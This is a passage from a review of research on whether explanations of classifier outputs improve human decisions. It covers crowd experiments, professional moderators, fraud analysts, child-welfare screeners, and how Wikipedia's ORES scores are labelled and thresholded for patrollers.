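Deciding before seeing the classifier's output can also make people reluctant to change their minds. All participants in a study by Spillner and colleagues decided first, and doubling the time they spent on that decision reduced the odds that they later switched by 18%. When the output disagreed with their first choice, they switched to it 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. They could to some extent tell right outputs from wrong ones, but they still kept about half of the mistakes that the classifier could have corrected. The researchers ask whether deciding first lowers overreliance only by raising underreliance.

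The remedy would take more work on Wikipedia, where the patroller uses the flags to choose which edits to read. If she had to judge each edit before seeing whether it was flagged, she would have to read them all. A tool could instead show the flag but hide the explanation until she had made a first judgement. She would then form her own view of the edit, though she would still know that the classifier had flagged it.

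### Making explanations cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues take the opposite approach and reduce the effort of thinking. In five experiments with a total of 731 participants, they used mazes of varying difficulty and found that overreliance fell when the explanation saved people enough effort. Need for cognition made no detectable difference, though Cau and Spano suggest that the hard mazes may have made nearly everyone more inclined to accept the output.

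The developer has to find something that people can check quickly. The maze experiments used simulated outputs and explanations, so they show how people respond when a quick check is available, but not that LIME or Shapley values can provide one.

### Deciding in advance when to trust the classifier

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) have a person study the classifier before it is used and write rules for when it may act, instead of deciding on each prediction. They tested keyword rules for toxic comments. If a moderator chose a certain insult as a keyword, the system would report a comment only if it contained the insult and the classifier also classified it as toxic. Many moderators on the discussion site Reddit already write rules that report every comment with a given word, but such rules also catch friendly swearing.

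Each of the 240 crowd workers in the experiment had to write at least ten rules. Half worked with comments from Wikipedia, which the classifier was trained on, and half with comments from Reddit, where it was much less accurate. Within each half, one group wrote ordinary keyword rules without a classifier. A second group saw the classifier's labels, a third saw the labels and highlighted words, and a fourth saw both of these and a list of the words the classifier used most. The highlights were not strictly post-hoc explanations, because this classifier first selects words and then bases its label only on them. Participants earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless comments reported.

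Adding the rules made the classifier more precise on both sites. On Wikipedia comments, the combination also did better than keyword rules alone. On Reddit it did worse, partly because a few slurs there were very reliable signs of toxicity by themselves. Only 58% of the Reddit comments that the classifier scored above 0.93 were toxic. The researchers had once run a version of the classifier on a Reddit community, and its moderators asked them to switch it off because it reported too many harmless comments.

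Highlights and word lists helped people find rules more efficiently. This is one of the more promising uses of an explanation, since a person reads it once and the resulting rule applies to thousands of comments. However, toxic comments that match no rule go unreported, and the researchers did not try to measure how many a community would miss. The bonus also gave no more weight to a wrongly reported comment than to a correctly reported one, whereas the patroller in the previous section considers a wrongful revert three times as bad as missed damage.

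### What the experiments show together

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled early results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People who received an AI's output with an explanation made better decisions than people with no help, but no better decisions than people who received the output alone. The second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation.

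Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results comparing people and AI systems working together with the better of the two alone. They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual performance. The average was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the combination did worse on average than its better member. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI system, and to do worse than the system when the system was more accurate. Neither explanations nor displays of the system's confidence accounted for the differences between studies.

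In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspect that most of these experiments gave people no opportunity to learn. They reviewed the same 74 studies and found that the typical one had a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback, so participants never found out the right answers. Only 10 studies included a condition with feedback. In the reanalysis, a positive *g* again means that the human and AI together did better than the better of the two alone.

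| Studies | Results | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was associated with an increase of 0.60 among studies with explanations, but made no clear difference among studies without them. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable the classifier is. This is plausible, because someone who sees "unregistered editor" given as a reason fifty times, and learns each time whether the edit was damaging, can work out when that reason deserves attention.

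But the evidence for this is thin. The most encouraging row is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that included it may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the results. The effect kept its direction when the researchers controlled for each of the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined. The −0.31 compares people with the better of two performers, so it can be negative simply because the classifier was much more accurate than they were, even if explanations did no harm.

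Patrollers get less useful feedback. A patroller who wrongly reverts an edit may find out if another editor restores it, perhaps days later. If she leaves damage in place, she may never find out. Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

### Experiments since 2025

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 crowd workers to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model, and gave them feedback. The study compared no explanation, Shapley values, ordinary counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature. An ordinary counterfactual might state that the predicted price would be €50,000 lower if the house had 84 square metres of living space. The interval version might instead give a range of 80 to 90 square metres.

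In the first 20 estimates, people shown intervals came closer to the true price than people shown no explanation (*p* < 0.05). For the other two groups, the difference from no explanation was not significant (*p* = 0.08 for ordinary counterfactuals and 0.16 for Shapley values). The experiment doesn't support the abstract's claim of the "superiority" of intervals over the other explanations, because the differences between the explanations were not significant. In the next 20 trials, participants estimated the price and guessed the model's prediction before they saw either the prediction or the explanation. The groups did equally well, which suggests that people shown intervals had learned little about the model that they could apply to a new house.

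For each of 30 houses, participants then chose whether to answer themselves or let the model answer. The interval group chose the model more often than the group without explanations, but only when all the facts about the house were visible. This was often a good choice, because people tended to make larger errors than the model. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so we don't know whether intervals would also lead people to follow a bad model. Also, the model predicted a number, and a model that only turns a flag on or off may need a different explanation.

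In Cau and Spano's experiment, 288 participants each approved or refused eight loan applications under one of six conditions: no classifier, a classifier without an explanation, or a classifier with examples, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. Counterfactuals improved accuracy over the other kinds of assistance, mainly because people accepted correct outputs more often and with less mental effort. Feature attributions brought no such improvement. But participants also rated counterfactuals as less understandable, so a developer who chose an explanation by asking people what they found clear could have rejected the kind that improved their decisions.

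The wording of an explanation can persuade people even when it adds no information. Spillner and colleagues presented the same feature attributions as highlights, a bar chart or a text. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read the text switched to the classifier's answer 77% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with AI experience switched less often, 51% of the time when the classifier was right and 37% when it was wrong, and were a little better at telling the difference.

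Many participants hardly read the explanations. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants failed to follow it, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. On that case the classifier always agreed with the participant's first choice, and participants generally spent about half as long on outputs that agreed with them. Their overall accuracy still rose from 65.5% before they saw the output to 72.3% afterwards, and those who decided fastest did as well as the rest. But the classifier was right 73% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every output.

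Explanations written by language models are long and fluent, so they raise the same worry. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read such explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. Asking questions doesn't help people much if the answers mostly give reasons to accept the output. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) let people ask questions about a loan classifier in conversation instead of reading a fixed display. People felt they understood the classifier better and trusted it more, but they overrelied on it, and more so when a language model ran the conversation.

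### Replacing participants with language models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to simulate the participants. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 language models adapted versions of five published experiments. They asked whether the models would rank the explanations in the same order as people had, though they didn't expect the models to match people's scores.

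This method could work even if the models are inaccurate. Suppose people average 0.70 with one explanation and 0.60 with another, and a model overestimates both by 0.15. The model still ranks the two explanations in the right order. The order can reverse only if the model's errors for the two explanations differ by more than the gap between people's averages. The method is therefore least dependable when that gap is small, as it usually is in this field. In the sentiment experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, explanations changed accuracy by at most 0.02.

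For reliance, Kenny and colleagues used the income task from Chen and colleagues' experiment, in which people did best with similar past cases, next best with no classifier, and worst with highlighted features. Kenny and colleagues report that all 14 models produced rankings that correlated positively with this one. But three conditions can appear in only six orders, and three of those correlate positively with any given ranking. Four models reproduced the human order exactly, compared with an average of two or three expected from random ordering. Nine others swapped one neighbouring pair, ranking either no classifier above similar cases or highlights above no classifier. These nine were therefore wrong about whether one of the two explained outputs was better than no help.

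The comparison also had no group that saw the output without an explanation, so even a perfect match would not have shown what the explanations added. A second test, on guessing people's occupations from short biographies, was less informative because the models were already so accurate that advice could barely improve their performance. A language model also processes every word of its prompt, whereas most of Spillner and colleagues' participants missed an instruction in the middle of an explanation. A simulated participant is therefore likely to give too much weight to details that people skip.

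Kenny and colleagues recommend using the method alongside tests with people, not instead of them. It might help a developer drop a hopeless design before paying for an experiment, but the results on reliance are too weak to help choose between two reasonable designs.

### From crowd workers to people who bear responsibility

Crowd experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can change one part of the display while keeping everything else the same. They can also recruit many people, and those that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had about 309 participants on average. If highlights make several hundred people accept wrong outputs more often, a developer who claims that highlights make people more critical has to account for that result. People other than crowd workers probably also skim explanations that confirm their own view.

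Nearly half of the reviewed papers used tasks unrelated to their participants' expertise. Expertise could affect how often an explanation helps or misleads a patroller. Her knowledge might help her reject a bad explanation, but she might also ignore a good one because she trusts her own routine. A crowd experiment can't show which happens more often, because its participants have no such routine.

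The error rates also differ. Spillner and colleagues' participants saw outputs that were right 73% of the time. By the English Wikipedia test counts in the first section, a patroller who looks only at flagged edits would find the flag wrong 63% of the time. This gives her many more opportunities to overrely, but also many more reminders that flags can be wrong. We therefore can't assume that an average from experiments with mostly correct outputs applies to her.

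Being responsible for mistakes could make people rely on a classifier less or more. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance when accuracy earned a larger bonus, so people who must answer for mistakes might check the classifier's advice more carefully. But a bonus rewards being right, while an employer or a complaints process may treat some mistakes more harshly than others. A fraud analyst who approves a payment against the classifier's advice and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so following the classifier may be safer for her even when she doubts it. Röber and colleagues paid participants £1.50 for roughly 25 minutes' work, with a chance of winning a £50 gift card that was higher for more accurate participants, but nobody had to explain a bad estimate.

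## Trials and interviews with working practitioners

Content moderators, fraud analysts and child-welfare screeners already have a routine for judging cases by the time a researcher shows them an explanation. The explanation has to improve on that routine, often within a minute.

### Social-media moderators

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, timed 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, none of them new hires, as they judged whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw a "generic explanation", a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw a "structured explanation", in which coloured tags marked the relevant words and how they related to the policy. For the post "immigrants are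 parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and used each block of posts in all three.

| Compared with the post alone | Generic | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators significantly faster | 5 | 9 |
| Moderators with no significant change | 13 | 13 |
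| Moderators significantly slower | 7 | 3 |
| Moderators who used the explanations consistently | 2 | 15 |
| Moderators who preferred this kind | 2 | 21 |

Moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post. Structured explanations reduced that time by 7.4%, which saves roughly 35 minutes in eight hours of reviewing. Neither structured nor generic explanations changed their accuracy significantly. The three moderators who were slower with structured explanations had all started with them, when the posts were still unfamiliar. In a survey afterwards, 84% preferred structured explanations. Most moderators looked at the generic ones only when in doubt, probably because they already knew the rules.

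Calabrese and colleagues took these explanations from a public dataset annotated by people, rather than from a classifier, and planted errors in them. One post in ten broke no rule but came with an explanation of why it did, and another one in ten broke a rule but had the wrong explanation. The best published model for producing such annotations had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 53%, and the researchers feared that such frequent errors would hide the value of a correct explanation.

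The saving of 1.34 seconds therefore applies to explanations that are right 80% of the time. If a wrong explanation slowed a moderator down by as much as a right one saved, the saving would disappear once half the explanations were wrong. Newer models may produce better tags, but a developer would have to measure the tags' error rate before expecting the same benefit.

The result also provides little evidence about LIME or Shapley values, because the tags show how words might break the policy, not how they affected a score. A moderator can check a tag by reading the sentence, so the result fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

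The conditions were also favourable because 90% of the posts broke a rule, so a moderator who marked every post as a violation would have been right 90% of the time. When they saw only the post, individual moderators scored between 73% and 92%. The researchers looked separately at harmless posts and at posts with wrong explanations, and found no significant drop in accuracy on either. But they scored the moderators against crowd workers' labels, so some decisions counted as errors may have been correct.

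Moderators still had to read the whole post for context. In their regular work, they were most often unsure because they didn't know the slang, symbols or cultural background. The researchers suggest adding a written explanation for such posts, which might improve accuracy but would not save time.

### Fraud analysts

Two experiments tested real post-hoc explanations with the same three fraud analysts, who reviewed orders from an online retailer. The retailer's classifier automatically approves orders with low scores and declines those with high scores. Analysts review the uncertain orders in between, where an explanation seems most likely to be useful.

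Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, first showed the analysts only the transaction, then added the score, and finally an explanation from TreeSHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (another attribution method for tree-based models). Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different design in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*.

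| What analysts saw | 2021 accuracy | 2021 seconds | 2022 accuracy | 2022 revenue lost | 2022 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Transaction and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| The same, with TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| The same, with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
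| The same, with random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| The same, with irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, the score made analysts faster but less accurate (*p* = 0.08, which the researchers counted as significant). Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but their advantage over the score alone was not statistically significant. Half of the transactions were fraudulent by design, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time, about as often as the analysts were with the score.

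The second experiment used the actual fraud rate among reviewed transactions, 15%. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they can in their normal work, and each time they did, the researchers added ten minutes to the decision time. Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300. In two new conditions, analysts saw meaningless explanations, with features either picked at random or plainly irrelevant, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

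The most important change was to measure mistakes in money. Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost. With the values they chose, the formula is

$$\text{revenue lost}=\frac{0.8\,D+3\,F}{4\,L}$$

where *D* is the total value of legitimate orders that analysts declined, *F* the total value of fraudulent orders they approved, and *L* the total value of all legitimate orders. The 4 counts the order itself and three times its value in expected later purchases. A declined customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never coming back, which gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. The researchers settled on these values after the experiment, using transaction data and the analysts' advice.

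Approving a fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as declining a legitimate order of the same value. For the patroller in the earlier example, the other kind of error is worse. Ranking by accuracy can give the opposite order to ranking by lost revenue. An analyst who approved every transaction would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, she would lose about 13% of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest loss, though neither figure differed significantly from those for the score alone.

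None of the explanations significantly improved decisions over the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower, and the meaningless explanations did about as well as the real ones. The score itself saved 28 seconds per transaction. Of those, 22 seconds came from a fall in the share of cases analysts passed on, from 5.9% to 2.2%, at ten minutes per case.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as drastically different from those of the first experiment. The effect of the score did reverse, lowering accuracy in the first experiment and raising it in the second. The findings on explanations differed much less, and neither experiment showed that an explanation improved decisions once analysts had the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier researchers attributed a significant gain in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues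 reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

The analysts were still more confident with LIME, sure of 36% of their decisions compared with 24% with the score. They noticed that the meaningless explanations were poor and rated the information on the screen much lower, but this had no clear effect on their decisions.

Practice may have affected the times, because all the analysts went through the stages in the same order. In the second experiment, they saw TreeSHAP explanations first and the meaningless ones last, by which time the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. In interviews, one analyst described giving up on explanations that made no sense and working faster as a result, while another checked them carefully. The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against other data, and information about how accurate an explanation had been on earlier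 transactions. One suggested putting the important details on one screen to avoid scrolling.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues for not testing the model without its explanations. In that study, five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low blood oxygen during surgery better with the model and its explanations than on their own, so it is unclear how much the explanations added.

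### Child-welfare screeners

Child-welfare screeners decide whether to investigate a report that a child may be at risk. For *Sibyl* (2021), Zytek, Liu and colleagues worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk model. The model gives a score from 1 to 20 based on how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. Teams spend five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going through its details and weighing signs of danger against signs of protection.

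The researchers first watched three teams use the bare score on past cases. The teams tended to disregard it when it contradicted their own judgement, although one team looked at a family's history again because of a high score. One team didn't understand the score well enough to use it. When asked what would help, screeners wanted to know why the model gave a score and how much each factor counted. They also wanted to know what could change to reduce a child's risk, but the model can't show this because it learned correlations, not causes.

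The researchers then designed five displays and asked the screeners about them.

| Display | Screeners' response |
|---|---|
| Shapley values for the case | The most helpful by far |
| A page for changing facts and seeing the new score | Useful for supervision, but people might take it as advice on what to do |
| Similar past cases | Unsuitable for decisions, because of bias and self-fulfilling prophecies |
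| Overall importance of each factor | Useful for training, too much to read during a case |
| Past scores and their outcomes | Useful for training, too much to read during a case |

In the final test, 13 screeners judged up to seven cases each and found the Shapley values helpful in 92% of their case reviews. They never listed the overall importance of factors as helpful. Similar cases had done well as explanations in some crowd experiments, but they had already been dropped from this test. Screeners' training discourages them from judging one family by what happened to another, whereas someone predicting a stranger's income has little reason to object to precedents. Other child-welfare workers may share the screeners' objection. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) cites "Why do I care what's similar?", a study of interface designs, and a 2022 study by Kawakami, Sivaraman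 and colleagues on what such workers want from algorithmic support.

The screeners also knew things the model did not take into account. One pointed out that a case belonged with the police, and another that an ongoing investigation might have dealt with the report. Screeners consider whether a trusted adult is active in the child's life, or whether a mother has taken steps to keep an aggressive partner away from her children. The researchers describe the model's inputs as records such as ages, earlier reports and court involvement. An accurate list of Shapley values can help a screener notice that the model has left out such a fact, but only if she already knows the fact and looks for it.

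The model's explanations confused people even though it was a regression, a weighted sum that specialists usually consider readable. It had 461 inputs, including a child's age in years and separate yes-or-no entries for each age group. One participant could not believe that having two parents with missing dates of birth made a child safer. The researchers responded by showing only ten factors at first, merging the age entries and replacing "true" and "false" with plain statements such as "child does not have siblings". They also labelled the factors "risk" and "protective", because "positive", which engineers use to mean a higher risk score, sounds like good news to a screener.

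Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations improved decisions. To protect families, they combined real accounts from callers with synthetic records, so the cases had no true outcomes. Some participants noticed that the accounts and the records didn't match. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own intuition, which isn't evidence that the model was right.

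The researchers also ran the test with 12 data and social scientists who had no screening experience. They reported relying heavily on the model in 46% of their reviews, compared with 16% for the screeners. One deferred to it completely because she could not make sense of the case. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that findings of overreliance among crowd workers may not apply to people who know the task.

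### Showing where colleagues would disagree

Moderators may also want to know how their colleagues would judge a post. On Reddit, volunteers enforce each community's rules, and usually one person makes each decision. One audit found that two moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a tool that predicts how each member of a moderation team would vote on a comment. If it predicts a split, it recommends that several moderators vote instead of one. The moderator can open a chart of the predicted votes.

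A moderator can learn from this chart that a case may be harder than it looks, which a list of influential words would not show. The chart doesn't explain a score in the usual sense, because it doesn't show why the model expects anyone to vote a certain way.

The researchers tested the method in simulations with crowd workers' labels. They counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of the comment's labellers. On a large set of comments rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel achieved nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller set, where crowd workers applied a real Reddit rule against rudeness, it took about 60%. On this smaller set, the model and a person each predicted disagreement with 62% accuracy.

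The best cases to send to a panel were those where the first person's decision differed from the predicted majority. Sending the cases with the closest predicted votes did little to improve consistency. Suppose nine in ten moderators would keep a comment and the first one removes it. Two colleagues voting independently would both vote to keep it, overturning the removal, 81% of the time. If only six in ten moderators would keep it, they would do so 36% of the time.

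Six moderators tried the tool for about 20 minutes each, acting as newcomers to a community with unfamiliar rules. All six started panels when they were unsure, and five considered starting one when the prediction differed from their own decision. Four also took agreement with the model as a reason not to involve anyone else. One would probably follow the model when unsure if its prediction seemed certain, which could spread the model's mistakes without any colleague seeing them. The model was wrong on 25% of the comments in this test.

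Koshy and colleagues had also interviewed eight moderators before building the tool. Five worried about the extra work, and one doubted that agreement was always worth the effort for volunteers with jobs and children. Others thought the tool would reassure new moderators, because someone would catch their mistakes. The studies didn't follow a team using it on live cases, so they don't show whether it would make real decisions more consistent. More consistent decisions might also be no more accurate, since a team can consistently misapply its own rule.

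### Speed, accuracy and preference compared

| Study | Practitioners | Speed | Decisions | Preference or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | 25 moderators | Faster with structured explanations only | No significant change in accuracy | 84% preferred structured explanations |
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | No significant change from the score alone | No significant change from the score alone | Rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster |
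| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same 3 analysts | Slower with two of three methods | No significant change from the score alone | More confident with explanations |
| Zytek and colleagues | 13 screeners in the final test | Not tested | Not tested | Shapley values helpful in 92% of reviews |
| Koshy and colleagues | 8 moderators interviewed, 6 in the trial | Not tested | More consistent in simulations with crowd workers' labels | 5 of 6 found it helpful as newcomers |

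In these studies, practitioners' preferences did not reliably predict their performance. Moderators preferred the explanations that made them faster, but fraud analysts felt more confident with explanations that slowed them down or made no difference. We therefore can't tell from the screeners' approval of Shapley values whether these explanations made their decisions better, worse or no different. There is some reason to doubt that they helped, because the fraud analysts saw the same kind of explanation and did not benefit from it. However, the analysts had less than a minute for most cases, while the screeners had several minutes.

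The fraud experiments were too small to rule out modest effects. With 500 transactions per condition and accuracy near 82%, the 90% margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 4 percentage points. If an explanation raised accuracy by 3 points, the experiment would probably miss it. More transactions would narrow this margin for the same three analysts, but would reveal little about how other analysts respond. The researchers couldn't recruit more analysts because only these three were available. The moderator trial is stronger on both counts, with 25 people and about 60,000 judgements.

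Trials with working professionals can still differ from their usual work. Nearly half of the Snapchat moderators found the posts different from those they usually review, and the fraud analysts missed the regular feedback they get at work. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that explanations may help more when people receive such feedback, so the fraud trials may underestimate what analysts could learn from explanations over several months.

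The mix of cases also matters. The score lowered the fraud analysts' accuracy in the first experiment, where half the transactions were fraudulent, and raised it in a later one, where 15% were. Other parts of the design also changed, so the fraud rate may not fully explain the difference. But both experiments used the same analysts at the same retailer, and recruiting more of them for the first would not have corrected its unrealistic fraud rate.

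## Which explanations Wikipedia editors have been offered

Wikipedia's software has given patrollers short labels, colours and general accuracy figures. Developers have also proposed showing the reasons behind individual scores, but the public records describe prototypes, plans and one refusal. Many of these records are on Phabricator, a public task tracker where Wikimedia Foundation staff and volunteers plan software.

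### Labels from editors and two models

Volunteers used a tool called Wiki Labels to judge, one edit at a time, whether each was damaging, and their judgements served as training data for ORES. Halfaker and Geiger explain that the tool hid who had made each edit to reduce bias against certain kinds of editors.

The classifier does receive information about the editor, though. If volunteers found more damage in edits by unregistered people, the classifier could learn to use registration as a clue. An explanation such as "unregistered editor +0.13" would then be based on information that the volunteers had not seen.

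The developers also learned from early discussions with patrollers that "damage" covered both deliberate harm and honest mistakes by editors who were trying to help. Patrollers wanted to respond to honest mistakes constructively, so the developers designed the labelling form to separate the two cases and trained one model for damage and another for good faith. Together, the two scores give patrollers information that a feature attribution for the damage score would not. An edit that scores high on both is probably an honest mistake, and the patroller can explain the rule to the newcomer instead of treating her as a vandal.

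### The score document

A patrolling tool sends ORES an edit's number and gets back a short text called a score document. For the damage model, the document gives a prediction, "true" or "false", and the probability of each. In one example from Halfaker and Geiger, the prediction is "false" with a confidence of 0.90. Models with more categories return a probability for each. One version of an article received 0.75 for "Start", a low quality grade, 0.16 for "Stub", the lowest grade, and 0.09 for the other four grades combined.

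The score document contains no reasons for the score, and the tool's developer decides how much of it people see. The developer might show the predicted grade, a chart of the probabilities or just a colour. Developers, and anyone else who can write the request, can also get the model's test results from ORES and find out how often a flag was wrong. The counts in the first section come from those results. Halfaker and Geiger met several people with little or no programming experience who read score documents in their browsers, but most patrollers see scores only through a tool.

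### From thresholds to words and colours

In October 2016, a team at the Foundation began to redesign Recent Changes, the list of new edits that many patrollers work from. The team wanted to let people filter the list by ORES score, so it had to divide the scores into levels and name them. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters* lists the ranges under discussion that November. Of the filters listed there, the first four use the damage score and the last three use the good-faith score.

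| Filter | Score range | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely good | 0–0.55 | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| May have problems | 0.16–1 | 14.9% | 91.1% |
| Likely have problems | 0.75–1 | 43% | 46% |
| Very likely have problems | 0.94–1 | 90% | 8.3% |
| Very likely good faith | 0.35–1 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| May be bad faith | 0–0.65 | 18.8% | 77% |
| Likely bad faith | 0–0.15 | 49.1% | 26% |

Some of these labels could mislead someone who takes them literally. More than half of the edits labeled "likely have problems" have none. An edit that scores 0.30 is labeled both "very likely good" and "may have problems". Both labels are accurate, since most such edits are fine and a few are not, but a patroller who sees only one could get the wrong impression.

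The "very likely have problems" label caused the most debate. According to an early description on Wikimedia Phabricator (2016), the filter would find the most obvious 30% of flawed edits with high accuracy. Halfaker calculated that catching 30% would require a threshold of about 0.846, at which only 55% of the selected edits would be damaging. For 90% of the selected edits to be damaging, the threshold would have to be 0.94, and the filter would catch only 8.3% of damaging edits. A colleague thought 55% was too low to call "very likely" but worried that 8.3% would yield fewer than four hits in a list of 500 edits. Halfaker replied that 55% was 22 times better than chance, which seemed "pretty likely" to him, and suggested letting users decide. According to the approved text, also on Wikimedia Phabricator, the filter finds the most obvious 10% of flawed edits.

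Each of them had a point. A patroller deciding which edit to read first needs to know how much more suspicious an edit is than the average one. She needs the probability that it is damaging when she decides whether to revert it without reading it, and 55% is far too low to justify doing so. A single phrase such as "very likely" can't convey both the comparison and the probability.

The table also shows that the score was not a calibrated probability. Only 43% of the edits scoring 0.75 or more were damaging, when at least 75% should have been. A likely reason is that training gave each damaging edit ten times the weight of a good one, a setting that Ye, Yuan and colleagues copied when they rebuilt the English model in *Wikipedia ORES Explorer*. A model that fitted such data perfectly would report ten times the true odds of damage, so a score of 0.5 would mean a probability of about 9%, and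 0.82 about 31%. Showing patrollers the score as a "probability of damage" would therefore have misled them more than a label based on measured precision.

Patrollers could find the precision behind the labels by following two links. The first, labelled "What's this?", opened a pop-up, whose text is on Wikimedia Phabricator, explaining that stricter filters raise fewer false alarms but miss more of their targets. The pop-up linked to MediaWiki's help page *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, which gives figures for English Wikipedia. According to that page, "may have problems" catches about 82% of problem edits and is right about 15% of the time, compared with about 5% for edits picked at random. The "good" filters are right about 99% of the time, which the page presents as a strength, but picking edits at random would do nearly as well, because on the same figures about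 95% of all edits are good.

The help page recommends highlighting edits in colour so that patrollers don't have to choose between a broad filter and a precise one. A patroller can list every edit that "may have problems" and highlight the "likely" ones in yellow and the "very likely" ones in red, with orange where the two overlap. This lets her start with the most suspicious edits without hiding the rest. The colours rank the edits but don't show why an edit is suspicious.

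The same label can also describe quite different filters on different wikis, so a patroller who moves between wikis can't assume that it means what it did before. "Likely have problems" catches 91% of problem edits on Polish Wikipedia and 34% on English Wikipedia. Where a model performed poorly, an engineer judged by eye which levels to keep, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Formalize fallback rules for automatically determining ORES threshold levels*.

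### What one threshold means for a patroller

Tool builders could ask ORES for a threshold that met a stated goal. For example, they could ask it to filter out as many edits as possible while still catching at least 75% of the damage. Halfaker and Geiger report that for English Wikipedia this gave a threshold of 0.299, with a recall of 0.751 and a precision of 0.215. The filter removed 88% of edits from the patroller's list. For 10,000 edits, these figures imply roughly the following counts:

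| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 258 | 86 | 344 |
| Not damaging | 942 | 8,714 | 9,656 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Slightly more than one in five flagged edits are damaging, compared with one in 29 of all edits. At six seconds per edit, reading only the flagged ones takes the patroller two hours instead of almost 17. The filter is therefore very useful for choosing what to read, but she can't treat a flag as a reason to revert.

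A figure in the same paper gives slightly different results for the same request: a threshold of 0.32, a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.23 and 89% of edits filtered out. The difference is about 100 flagged edits in 10,000 and doesn't change the conclusion. Both sets of results imply that about 3.4% of edits are damaging, slightly fewer than the 3.8% in the test counts in the first section. Adjusting those counts to the lower rate reduces their precision from 0.37 to 0.34, which is probably why the published summary gave the lower number.

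Patrollers who want to catch more damaging edits must read many more edits. In an example on Wikimedia Phabricator's *more better model information and threshold optimizations*, a threshold of 0.148 catches 91% of damaging edits but leaves patrollers about 26% of all edits to read, more than twice as many as the threshold above.

### Changing one input and scoring again

People who used ORES also wanted to explore the reasons behind its predictions. The developers responded with feature injection, which lets anyone change an input and request a new score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test when someone has a specific question about a model.

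Halfaker and Geiger test how registration affects the score of one edit. The damage score is 0.061 if the editor is registered and 0.088 if not. Both scores are well below 0.16, where the "may have problems" filter began, so registration would not affect whether the edit appeared in that filter. A patroller who saw only that not having an account raised the score might think it mattered more than it did.

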